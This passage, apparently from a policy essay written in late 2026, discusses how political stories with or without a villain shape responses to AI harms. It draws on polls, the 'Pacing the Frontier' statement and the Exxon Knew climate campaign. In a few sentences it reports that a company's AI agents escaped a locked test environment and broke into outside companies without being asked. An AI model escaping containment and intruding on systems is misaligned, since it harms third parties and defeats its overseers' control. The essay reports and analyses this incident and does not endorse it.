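Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to decide for themselves. Only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of inequality, so the loss of independence is the less partisan worry. Some respondents may have been thinking of pupils who can't write an essay without a chatbot, rather than a state that no longer needs its citizens. Even so, respondents took the question seriously without being given a culprit.

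### Governments and China

Many Americans blame the government for failing to act. The Los Angeles Times reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government was going to let the companies "do whatever they want". In a CBS News survey in May, two-thirds of respondents doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately.

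Voters disagree about which part of government has failed, or which should take over. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked 1,330 people whether the federal government or state governments should lead on regulating AI, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure. In an NBC News poll that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI, 19% thought Democrats were, and 33% thought neither party was good at it.

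AI executives also blame the government, but more politely. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Treebeard means well, so this is an inadvertent story, in which neglect causes the harm.

Trump's own story is about a contest between countries. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and reports that he called fear of AI a hoax. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. China is a useful villain for opponents of regulation because every restriction on an American company then looks like help for a rival.

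Public support for this argument depends on how pollsters ask. Most people in the September CBS News survey thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. But when Fox News made voters choose, eight in ten preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control highly important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

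Chinese state media tell the same story with the roles reversed. In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down, but he also wanted to keep advanced chips away from China. The Global Times, a state newspaper quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, compare the United States, China and the European Union. They define national narratives as collective, historically rooted stories about who a people are and what their government should do about technology. They argue that these stories, along with economic interests and technical disagreements, help explain why the three have such different AI policies. Because national stories are hard to change, they recommend cooperating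 in narrow technical areas where everyone needs the same thing. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, goes further, arguing that the stories policymakers tell themselves determine what gets regulated at all. If she is right, a government that sees AI mainly as a contest with a foreign rival will find it natural to control chip exports, but may never think of a benefits office with no caseworkers as an AI problem.

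The China story could also make competition worse. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, increasing the winner's gain reduces the room for an agreement to slow down more than changing any other input does. The claim "Whoever wins AI, wins" puts that gain at its maximum. The result comes from a model rather than a study of governments, but it is plausible that leaders have less reason to stop racing if they believe the winner takes everything.

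### A villain with an address

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, voters acted on AI mainly by opposing data centres. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Earlier in the year, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) described a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in which 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

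Unlike gradual disempowerment, a data centre has an owner, neighbours who can hear it, and a local authority that can refuse permission. Opponents of data centres therefore got rules adopted, which is the hardest of the three kinds of political traction. But the rules do little to change the incentives behind gradual disempowerment. A company that can't build in one county can try another, and its customers will automate their offices just as fast.

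The parties and campaign groups still disagree about what the 2026 midterms meant. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, and that groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to win races despite their spending. Stan (2026) adds in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans these groups backed lost. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek event that AI was "the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. However, when voters were asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

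These findings are compatible, because people can be hostile to an industry and still vote on the price of groceries. Blue Rose had already ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, but noted that its importance had risen more than any other's. Hostility has not grown steadily. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a survey from early October, 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

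Mills also reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt the world was spinning faster and was "less and less in their control". This is almost a description of gradual disempowerment, though the voters had probably never heard of the idea. They already had this feeling when they turned against the data centre, which was something they could vote against.

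### The race, as told by the racers

In the second half of 2026, AI companies and their employees told a story with no villain, in which competition keeps everyone from slowing down. Employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The list of signatories that akrolsmir (2026) copied on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous.

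According to the signatories, AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Society may need to buy time, they argue, but every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

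Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the others do, so everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated. The comparison supports the signatories' case for an outside authority, because the players can't fix the problem by being nicer.

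The statement is cautious. As The Decoder points out, it does not call for a pause, and its signatories disagree with each other. Leaving out the accusation is the simplest way to get people with different views to sign. The superintelligence petition of October 2025 also accused no one, but it proposed a bolder remedy. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed its call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Both texts have a moral and no villain, so campaigners can leave out the villain and still be specific about the remedy.

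Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), who heads one of the leading AI companies, told the story of competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He wrote it because AI had started to speed up its own development and because, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. Milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, so Amodei thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as "the failure of one company", although critics could easily have blamed it on one company's carelessness.

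This is one of the moves Stone described, because it attributes a problem to a system rather than a single culprit. Amodei was candid in mentioning his own company's incidents, but describing the problem as industry-wide was also convenient, since that is less embarrassing for each company. The description may well be correct anyway, and we can't tell from the essay alone how much he was motivated by candour and how much by convenience.

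His remedy has three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier".

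Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of this diagnosis, calling a handful of unregulated companies racing for market share "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Trump was suspicious for a different reason, asking when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. In reply, The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. For instance, a rule that every developer must host evaluators could cost a rich company less than it costs a small rival.

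Amodei returned to the subject in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He now put more weight on choice than on competition, and wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. He also admitted to a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a company that leads the field can set a better example for others but also makes the field move faster. He still opposed stopping AI development, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first, so his story does have a foreign government as a villain in the background.

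Someone who describes a competitive race while taking part in it isn't necessarily a hypocrite, and insiders may know the pressure best. A reasonable test, as with lobbying, is whether they support a rule that would bind their own company as well as its rivals. Amodei does better on this test than a company that lobbies against every bill. In November, he outlined a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a power to control the pace of all frontier AI development. His support will face a harder test if a legislature writes a version that burdens Anthropic more than he expected.

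However, both men and the signatories worry mainly about AI that improves too quickly for anyone to control, rather than about gradual disempowerment. Ministries and firms could go on replacing people with AI even if its development were well paced and every laboratory had excellent evaluators.

### Two harms of 2026

Two harms from the same year roughly show how politicians respond when there is a culprit and when there isn't. In July, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. The incident had dates, identifiable victims and a company that admitted the break-ins. Anthropic later made disclosures about its own models. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

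The other harm is a slow change in work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their update begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they were not claiming a general collapse in employment. The cause is disputed because technology companies had already begun hiring fewer people before AI models became good at the work, and higher interest rates could explain part of the gap. The change has no single date, and a graduate who didn't get an interview can't tell whether AI was the reason.

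Majorities in the ABC News survey saw a high risk of both hacking and job losses, and Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Officials responded quickly to the intrusions. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI in October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the subpoenas cover marketing materials and documents about the incidents and safeguards, and that the agency reportedly plans to question top executives. A day earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. The heads of several tech companies also signed a White House accord promising to police themselves. The United States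 and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is the kind of narrow technical cooperation that Yang and colleagues recommend.

AI's effects on work produced more warnings than investigations. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) describes a July statement in which more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments to prepare for a transformation that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Fortune (2026) reports a poll by the Milken Institute and Harris in which 80% of Americans wanted the government to start preparing programmes for displaced workers. Among business leaders, 88% thought individual companies couldn't prepare the workforce for AI on their own. These leaders sound a little like the employers who wanted workers' compensation, although they were asking for help with training and had not offered to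 limit automation. Trump has said that people always predict technology will kill jobs, and that "if you're smart" you end up doing great.

California adopted a rule that bans letting AI alone decide to fire someone. In October 2025, the governor had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar ban.

Laws and promises could slow gradual disempowerment by changing the incentives against holding back, or by preserving institutions' dependence on people. The responses to the two harms do little of either.

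| Response | Harm | Effect on incentives | Effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC subpoenas | Intrusions | Some, if careless testing becomes more expensive | None |
| Lawsuit by eight states | Intrusions | Some, if OpenAI has to pay or change its conduct | None |
| White House accord | Intrusions and other safety risks | Weak, because companies can break a voluntary promise | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Intrusions and other safety risks | Potentially useful, since rivals could check that others have slowed down | None |
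| US–China hotline | Intrusions and other incidents | Little | None |
| California's ban | Change in work | Some, because employers in the state can't gain by removing the last human from the decision | A little, in one kind of decision |

California's law comes closest to the structural remedy for the invented benefits office, because it applies to all covered employers at once. But it protects the human role in firing decisions, not the job itself, so a manager who approves forty dismissals an hour on a computer's advice might comply. It also does nothing for young people whom companies never hire.

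The proposals that nobody has adopted would do more. A limit on how fast AI may improve itself would change the incentives of every laboratory it covered. Financial responsibility for lost jobs, which 55% of Blue Rose's respondents supported, would change the incentives of the companies that sell AI, but someone would first have to prove which jobs AI had eliminated.

### Why the comparison can't isolate the culprit

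The two harms differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that one led to subpoenas, and the other to open letters, because only the first had a culprit.

The intrusions would probably have attracted more official interest than the change in work even if nobody had known who was responsible, because they were sudden and the change in work was slow. Breaking into computers is also illegal, unlike hiring fewer graduates. The FTC and the attorneys general could use existing laws without having to persuade a legislature to pass new ones. Some of the victims were companies that could investigate and complain. Leaders of the AI industry were also asking the government to do something about AI systems that escape control, and industry leaders rarely ask for that with any harm.

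The outcomes are also hard to compare. An agency can send a subpoena within weeks, but a law can take years, so a count made at the end of 2026 favours harms that agencies already have the power to act on. A binding state law addressed the harm without an agreed culprit, while most responses to the intrusions were investigations or voluntary promises. That difference isn't clear evidence against the idea that blaming a villain helps bring about action, because supporters of the 2025 bill in California called it the No Robo Bosses Act, which suggests that they did have a villain in mind.

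The two harms also affected each other. Someone who read about the intrusions in August may have told a pollster in September that AI worried them and voted against a data centre in November. Politicians responded to the overall public mood shortly before an election.

A fairer comparison would use similar harms that were blamed on different causes. For example, researchers could take layoffs of similar size in the same states, some that employers attributed to AI and some to the economy, and count how often legislators held a hearing or introduced a bill. Challenger already records the reasons employers give. Employers choose those reasons for their own purposes, so the two groups would still differ somewhat, but much less than a break-in differs from a job advertisement that never appeared.

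## What does blaming an actor gain, and what does it distort?

Climate change used to be a standard example of a harm that everybody causes. Drivers, farmers, airlines and power stations all emit greenhouse gases, mostly for ordinary reasons, and hardly any of them makes much difference alone. Since 2015, American campaigners using the slogan "Exxon Knew" have retold much of this as a story about oil companies that knew the danger and lied about it. Their campaign has run for more than ten years, long enough to give a fair idea of what campaigners could gain and lose by blaming an AI company for gradual disempowerment.

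### How climate change acquired a culprit

The campaign took its strategy from the fight against tobacco. *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* (2023), a Breakthrough Institute essay critical of the campaign, traces it to a 2012 workshop hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. Two dozen academics, campaigners and lawyers discussed what climate activists could learn from the lawsuits against cigarette makers. They favoured legal action, partly to obtain documents, and "a narrative that creates public outrage". In July 2015, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) published seven "deception dossiers" of internal papers from oil companies and trade associations, which had come from leaks, lawsuits and freedom of information requests.

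The documents about Exxon followed that September. Reporters at InsideClimate News had spent eight months interviewing former employees, scientists and officials and reading hundreds of pages of company records, many from between 1977 and 1986. Exxon had once taken climate change seriously. Inside Climate News' *The Impact of ‘Exxon Knew’ Smoking-Gun Documents Endures* describes a project aboard one of its tankers, from 1979 to 1982, to measure carbon dioxide in the ocean and the air. In the late 1980s, the company cut back this research. It then helped spread doubt about its own scientists' conclusions and lobbied against limits on emissions. Fortune (2015) noted that in the 1990s Exxon had been a leader of the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group. By the end of the year, Democracy Now!'s *Exxon’s Climate Cover-Up Just Got Bigger* (2015) was reporting that nearly every major oil company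 had done much the same.

Exxon presumably didn't want the climate to warm, so its conduct looks most like what Stone called a calculated risk. Politicians have since used the documents to argue that disasters are not accidents. Jill Tokuda, who represents Hawaii in Congress, lists droughts, fires and floods and says "this is not just 'bad weather'", according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Local groups, officials decry bills to protect "Big Oil"* (2026).

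The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity, had paid for a second team of reporters, at Columbia University, who reached similar conclusions. The fund wrote in The New York Review of Books that it hoped the exposure would show people how artificial the climate "debate" had been and so build support for strong policies. (The Rockefellers made their fortune from Standard Oil, Exxon's ancestor.) In reply, ExxonMobil's *Understanding the ExxonKnew controversy* (2020) casts the company's critics as villains, accusing the Rockefellers of bankrolling the campaign and listing occasions when activists offered to brief state prosecutors.

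### The lawsuits in late 2026

New York's attorney general subpoenaed ExxonMobil in November 2015, less than two months after the first articles. The resulting case, about what the company had told its investors, failed at trial in 2019. In most later lawsuits, the plaintiffs argue instead that deceptive marketing led people to burn more oil and gas, and that the companies should pay part of the cost of the resulting heat, fires and floods. Common Dreams' *75% of Likely US Voters Oppose Giving Big Oil Immunity* counts active cases by 11 states, the District of Columbia, at least two tribal governments and dozens of towns and counties.

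New York and Vermont also passed "superfund" laws. New York's would have charged the largest producers a total of $75 billion over 25 years, divided in proportion to their past emissions, to pay for things like stronger roads and storm drains.

The table shows where the main cases stood in late November, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026), National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future* and Adlin's *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case* (2026).

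| Case or law | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Boulder, Colorado, against ExxonMobil and Suncor | Before the US Supreme Court |
| Honolulu against several oil companies | In a state trial court, which refused to end the case early |
| Two tribes in Washington State | Going ahead after the companies failed to get a quick appeal |
| New York's superfund law | Blocked by two federal judges, on 31 August and 23 September |
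| Vermont's superfund law | In force, with a legal challenge pending |
| Michigan's claim that oil companies conspired against renewable energy | Dismissed on 22 September |
| Annapolis, Charleston and New Jersey | Dismissed, with New Jersey's appeal on hold |

*Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the Boulder case. The companies argue that federal law bars it. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly pointed to precedents that make pollution between states a federal matter. Justice Elena Kagan thought the case resembled the earlier suits over tobacco and opioids and called it "chapter three". The ruling should come by summer 2027. So far, the courts have mostly considered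 whether such cases may go ahead, and much less whether the deception caused the damage.

### Did opinion or policy change?

The Rockefeller Family Fund was in effect predicting that people who learn about the deception will want stronger climate policy. Some evidence suggests that they will blame the companies more. Truthout's *Here's How Conservatives Can Be Convinced to Blame Big Oil* reports a study in which conservatives' views changed after they read about the Exxon investigation. But the passage also compared oil companies to tobacco companies, so the investigation's findings alone may not explain the change. Center for Climate Integrity's *Public Opinion Research* claims that support for making oil companies pay often rises when people hear more about the deception and the costs of climate change. The centre campaigns for lawsuits against oil companies, so it has an interest in this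 result.

However, voters can want oil companies to pay for damage without wanting less oil. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities who study how people think about the climate, surveyed 930 registered voters in April 2026. It found that 59% would make fossil fuel companies pay for some of the damage to local communities and 53% supported more offshore drilling for oil and gas, so at least one in ten must have supported both. It also found that 78% were worried about the price of petrol. A politician might respond to these figures by suing Exxon while keeping petrol cheap.

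Of the three levels of political traction, the campaign has done best at getting attention. It has also reached official agendas many times, through subpoenas, lawsuits and bills. It has had little success getting rules adopted. Vermont's law is in force, but New York's is blocked. Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026) reports that 13 other states considered similar laws in 2026.

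The accused companies have also asked legislatures for protection, with some success. According to Common Dreams, ProPublica found at least 15 enacted or proposed bills in 11 states that would protect oil companies from climate claims. A federal bill, the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act, would dismiss existing lawsuits and prevent new ones. It failed in a House committee in September, but its sponsors could bring it back before the newly elected Congress takes over.

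The most important US climate law of the period did not depend on blame. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 mostly offered subsidies for clean energy, and it passed because of Senator Joe Manchin, whom a fellow Democrat had accused of holding weekly huddles with Exxon. Congress cut many of the subsidies in 2025. Anger at oil companies may have helped elect the people who voted for the law, but nobody has shown this.

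### Are there no villains in climate change?

The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research centre that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, thinks the campaign is wrong about the cause. Its essay relies on three facts. Governments own most of the world's fossil fuels, including about 80% of oil reserves and 60% of gas reserves, and control 14 of the 20 largest oil and gas companies. Countries outside the rich world consume most of these fuels, and private oil companies have the least influence there. And until recently the alternatives were very expensive. Wind power cost about $200 per megawatt-hour in 1990 and $50 in 2023, while solar power still cost nearly $400 in 2010.

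If this is right, most emissions would continue even if Exxon were sued out of existence, because people would still need energy and someone else would sell it to them. The deception may not have achieved much either, according to the essay, which cites the political scientists Dominik Stecula and Eric Merkley. They found little evidence that the denial campaign meaningfully reached the public.

The essay concedes that Exxon paid to spread doubt about climate science, and it calls for obstruction by oil companies to be "uncovered, condemned, and punished". But it is too generous to the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that Exxon funded, which it lists among the groups that did not question mainstream climate science. In 1998 the institute helped draft a plan to convince the public that the science was uncertain.

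Campaigners reply that the deception was real, deliberate and well documented. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Evidence Strengthens the Case for Climate Accountability* argues that the companies' own papers show they could foresee the harm and misled people about it. Stecula and Merkley themselves thought the campaign might have had an important influence on Republican politicians, who could vote down a carbon tax or a research budget and so affect every emitter in the country, including people who had never seen an Exxon advertisement. The high price of solar power is also less of an excuse than it seems. Solar became cheap partly because some governments paid for it while it was expensive, so a decade of obstruction could have delayed the alternatives too. Nobody knows how long that delay was, if there was one.

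The historians Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes trace the idea that "we are all to blame" partly to the oil industry's publicity. The Breakthrough Institute answers that environmentalists were preaching personal responsibility long before. Both could be true, and an idea can be correct even if an oil company likes it. But campaigners against gradual disempowerment can expect AI companies to like a story without a villain, for the reasons Stone gave.

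The institute is mostly talking about oil companies producing oil, while the campaigners are mostly talking about the companies lying and lobbying. A company could be easy to replace as a producer and still have made a large difference by opposing climate policy.

### What the campaigners gained

Naming Exxon rather than "industrial society" gave campaigners an opponent that had to answer them, because a company that ignores a lawsuit will lose it. Being able to sue matters most when legislators won't act. Michael Gerrard, a law professor at Columbia University, told the National Law Review that as long as Congress sets no national climate policy, environmentalists "will continue to use whatever legal levers they have".

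They also got a demand that voters can understand. New York's law had a total amount to be paid, a list of payers and a rule for dividing the amount among them. Kulveit and colleagues' summary of gradual disempowerment has none of these.

Lawsuits and investigations can also make evidence public, which was an aim of the 2012 workshop. The first Exxon papers came from journalists, but some of the dossiers drew on earlier court cases, and any climate case that reaches trial should produce more documents. For AI, such evidence could be useful even if the accuser lost. If the claimants at the invented benefits office sued the software company, they might find out whether it had told the ministry to expect every caseworker to leave within three years, which outsiders could not otherwise know.

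Finally, a shared opponent holds a coalition together. This is the fourth thing Stone thought a causal story could do, and it seems to have worked here. A coastal town that needs a sea wall and a mountain county with forest fires have little in common except the companies they are suing. In Hawaii, 55 local groups signed a letter against the bills that would protect oil companies. IBTimes UK's *Republican Bill Would Dismiss Existing Climate Lawsuits Against Oil Giants* reports that nearly 400 state and local officials and more than 500 climate organisations made a similar appeal to Democratic leaders in Congress.

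### What the story distorted

The remedies that follow from blame do little to reduce emissions, as their supporters acknowledge. Boulder's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the lawsuit "is not an effort to reduce emissions" and that, once consumers were properly informed, the companies could produce as much as the market would bear. Jamie Henn, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, defended New York's law in similar terms in Common Dreams' *'Far From the Last Word'*, saying it "does nothing to regulate future emissions".

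They had a good legal reason to talk like this. Regulating emissions that cross state lines is arguably the federal government's job, so a state is less open to legal challenge if it only seeks compensation. The law therefore encourages campaigners to ask for a remedy that doesn't change the incentives.

Critics of the lawsuits argue that they amount to a carbon tax, and one of the judges who blocked New York's law said it was in effect regulation. Henn has the stronger economic case on New York's law. A tax on each barrel makes the next barrel less profitable. A bill for what a company emitted between 2000 and 2024 doesn't depend on how much it produces next year, so the next barrel is as profitable as before, unless the company expects another bill later. An AI company that had to compensate workers for jobs lost before 2026 would be in the same position.

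Hawaii is suing oil companies, arguing that it would never have come to depend on fossil fuels if it had known the truth. But its governor wants to import natural gas to generate electricity. Kim Coco Iwamoto, a state legislator, complained at a rally against the federal bills that this "undermines our legal argument".

People may also feel that punishment has dealt with the problem. The climate cases can't show whether this happens, because no oil company has yet paid damages on this theory, but the tobacco settlement may be a guide. In 1998, the largest US cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. Most states spent only a small part of the money on preventing smoking. Because the payments depended partly on how many cigarettes the companies sold, the states also had a financial interest in continued smoking. Smoking did decline, partly because the companies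 raised prices to cover the payments.

Accusations can drive away people whose help is needed. Manchin voted for the climate law despite what fellow Democrats had said about him, but another senator might not have. Oil company engineers are also needed because they know how to build carbon dioxide pipelines. The risk is probably greater with AI, since more than a thousand employees of the leading companies have signed a statement asking for the means to slow down. These employees would be a campaign's best witnesses, and it would lose them if it called them all crooks.

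Both sides in the climate dispute show signs of the devil shift, the habit of stressing an opponent's power and malice. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the federal bill, claims that environmental groups are using the courts to "bankrupt our energy industry". Henn blamed the first ruling against New York on "a cabal of Big Oil lawyers, Republican attorneys general, and Trump administration stooges". But the judge was an Obama appointee who relied on a ruling by the appeals court above her, although some lawyers think that ruling did not bind her.

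Voters seem less divided about this than politicians are. All the federal bill's sponsors are Republicans, as are the 22 attorneys general who fought New York's law. But in an October poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, 67% of Republican voters opposed giving oil companies immunity, along with 83% of Democrats. The question was leading, because it included the phrase "the damages they have caused". Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that blaming oil companies has turned Republican voters against the lawsuits.

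The last problem is that accusers tend to blame whoever they can sue or pressure. ExxonMobil and Suncor are defendants in the Boulder case because an American court can make them pay. State-owned companies pump more than half of the world's oil, but foreign governments have broad protection from American lawsuits and care little about what Colorado voters think of them. With AI, the people accusers can sue or pressure may be minor figures, such as the director of the benefits office, whose name is on the contract.

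### A replacement test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural causes asks whether a harm would shrink if one agent behaved better. The same idea works with numbers. The harm to measure here is delegation, meaning the number of decisions that people hand over to AI systems. When a government punishes or stops one actor, the total falls by

s × (1 − r)

where s is that actor's share of all delegation, and r is the part of its share that reappears somewhere else. All the figures that follow are invented.

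Suppose that 100 equal firms each delegate 1,000 decisions a day to AI, for a total of 100,000. A court punishes one firm so severely that it closes, and its customers move to the other 99. Those firms delegate just as many decisions per customer, so each now delegates about ten more a day, and the total is still 100,000. Here s is 1%, r is 1, and the fall is zero.

Suppose three suppliers each provide the AI systems for 100,000 decisions a day. The government stops one, and the other two have no spare capacity. The total falls by a third, from 300,000 to 200,000. If the other two could each handle another 10,000, the total would fall by 27%.

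| Who is stopped | Share (s) | Part that reappears (r) | Fall in total delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 firms, customers move to rivals | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| One of 100 firms, customers do without | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| One of three suppliers, no spare capacity | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| One of three suppliers, a little spare capacity | 33% | 20% | 27% |
| One of three suppliers, after rivals have expanded | 33% | 100% | 0% |

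Blame matches causation when an actor caused a large share of the harm and nobody can take its place. Otherwise, punishing the actor may be fair but won't do much to reduce the harm.

An actor can also make a difference by influencing a rule. Suppose a bill would cut delegation by 40% at all 100 firms, and one firm's lobbying lowers the bill's chance of passing from 60% to 35%. On average, that lobbying adds 25% of 40%, or 10%, to total delegation. This is 10,000 decisions a day, compared with only 1,000 from the firm's own use of AI. But lobbyists can be replaced too, and if the trade association would have defeated the bill anyway, the firm's lobbying made little difference.

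These two calculations fit the two halves of the argument about Exxon. The company pumps a few per cent of the world's oil, and if it stopped, other producers would replace much of that. People who blame Exxon for producing oil are therefore blaming it for something that makes rather little difference. Its obstruction could have made a much bigger difference, if it changed what Congress did and other companies wouldn't have managed it without Exxon.

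The test leaves out deterrence. Punishing one firm might frighten the other 99 into delegating less. But each will fear losing customers if it cuts back alone, so the threat works only if they all expect the same treatment, which is close to a general rule. Under the tobacco settlement, states dealt with this problem by passing laws that made cigarette companies outside the agreement set money aside too, so that they could not undercut the ones that were paying.

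Nor does the test measure guilt, and the victims of a replaceable firm may deserve compensation whether or not the total changes.

### AI suppliers

The companies that are hardest to replace in the AI supply chain are far removed from the harm. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. If either stopped, others would need years to catch up, although firms could keep using the chips they already had. These two companies have enormous causal importance by the replacement test. But they have done nothing that most people would call wrong, and a campaign with ASML as its villain would be unfair and baffling. A government could still impose a rule on them, such as requiring them to report who is buying large numbers of chips, without accusing them of anything.

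AI laboratories are easier to replace, because several of them sell systems that can do much the same office work. Rivals need computing power to take on more customers, so if every data centre were full, stopping one laboratory could reduce the total for a while. The reduction might be brief, because the owners of the data centres that laboratory used could rent them to its rivals unless the government also shut those data centres down.

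Timing matters a lot because gradual disempowerment would take many years. A fall of a third that lasts eighteen months hardly affects where society is after twenty years, unless a legislature passes a law during those months.

The software company that sold the benefits office its system is probably the easiest supplier to replace, because a dozen others could build a similar product on the same AI model. A single local vote against a data centre has the same weakness, since the builder can go to the next county. If enough counties refused, builders would run short of sites, and the votes would begin to have the same effect as stopping a supplier.

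Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments gave developers a large causal role, and the test suggests they are partly right. A laboratory usually matters more than any one of its thousands of customers, though less than its fame suggests. Blame matches causation better when a leading laboratory uses its influence to weaken a rule that would have applied to all its rivals.

### Firms and offices that adopt AI

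Most private firms that adopt AI are like one of the 100. If an accounting firm with forty competitors gave up AI after a boycott, it would probably become more expensive and lose clients to those competitors. The boycott would punish the firm but barely change how much accounting is done by AI. The result is different for an adopter that has few rivals or whose customers can't leave. The only hospital in a region, for example, could keep human doctors in charge of its decisions without losing patients to competitors.

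Public bodies are often in this position. A claimant whose disability payment has stopped can't take the appeal to another office. If the director refuses to buy the AI system, people in her region keep their hearings, and r is close to zero. It stays there only until the finance ministry notices her costs and merges her office with its neighbour, which raises r to one.

Unlike the director, the ministry controls the budget and ranking for every office in the country. Its decisions affect all the hearings, and nobody else can take over if it changes its mind. If the caseworkers' union wants to blame someone in its leaflet, it would do better to name the ministry than the director, who could have saved the hearings for a few years at most.

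## Can a story keep the structural cause and still move people?

Campaigners who don't want to invent a villain can build a story around a hero or a victim, or blame a rule. Researchers have tested several kinds of story without a villain, and some shift opinion a little. But the experiments mostly compare a story with plain information or with no message, so they can't show how much persuasive effect a story loses when the villain is left out.

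### Somebody else as the hero

In *Characters matter*, Shanahan, Reinhold and colleagues write that NPF researchers have consistently found that stories with a hero shape people's opinions. That is a generous summary, given the mixed results of the climate and fracking experiments that Jones worked on. Gehring and Grigoletto also found that heroes did less than villains to help climate tweets spread.

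A hero also needs a fair chance of succeeding. In gradual disempowerment, a chief executive who refuses to automate loses her customers to a rival, so a truthful story about her would end badly. A better hero is someone who changes the conditions for all the competitors, such as a legislator with a bill or an official who abolishes a league table.

### The reader as the hero

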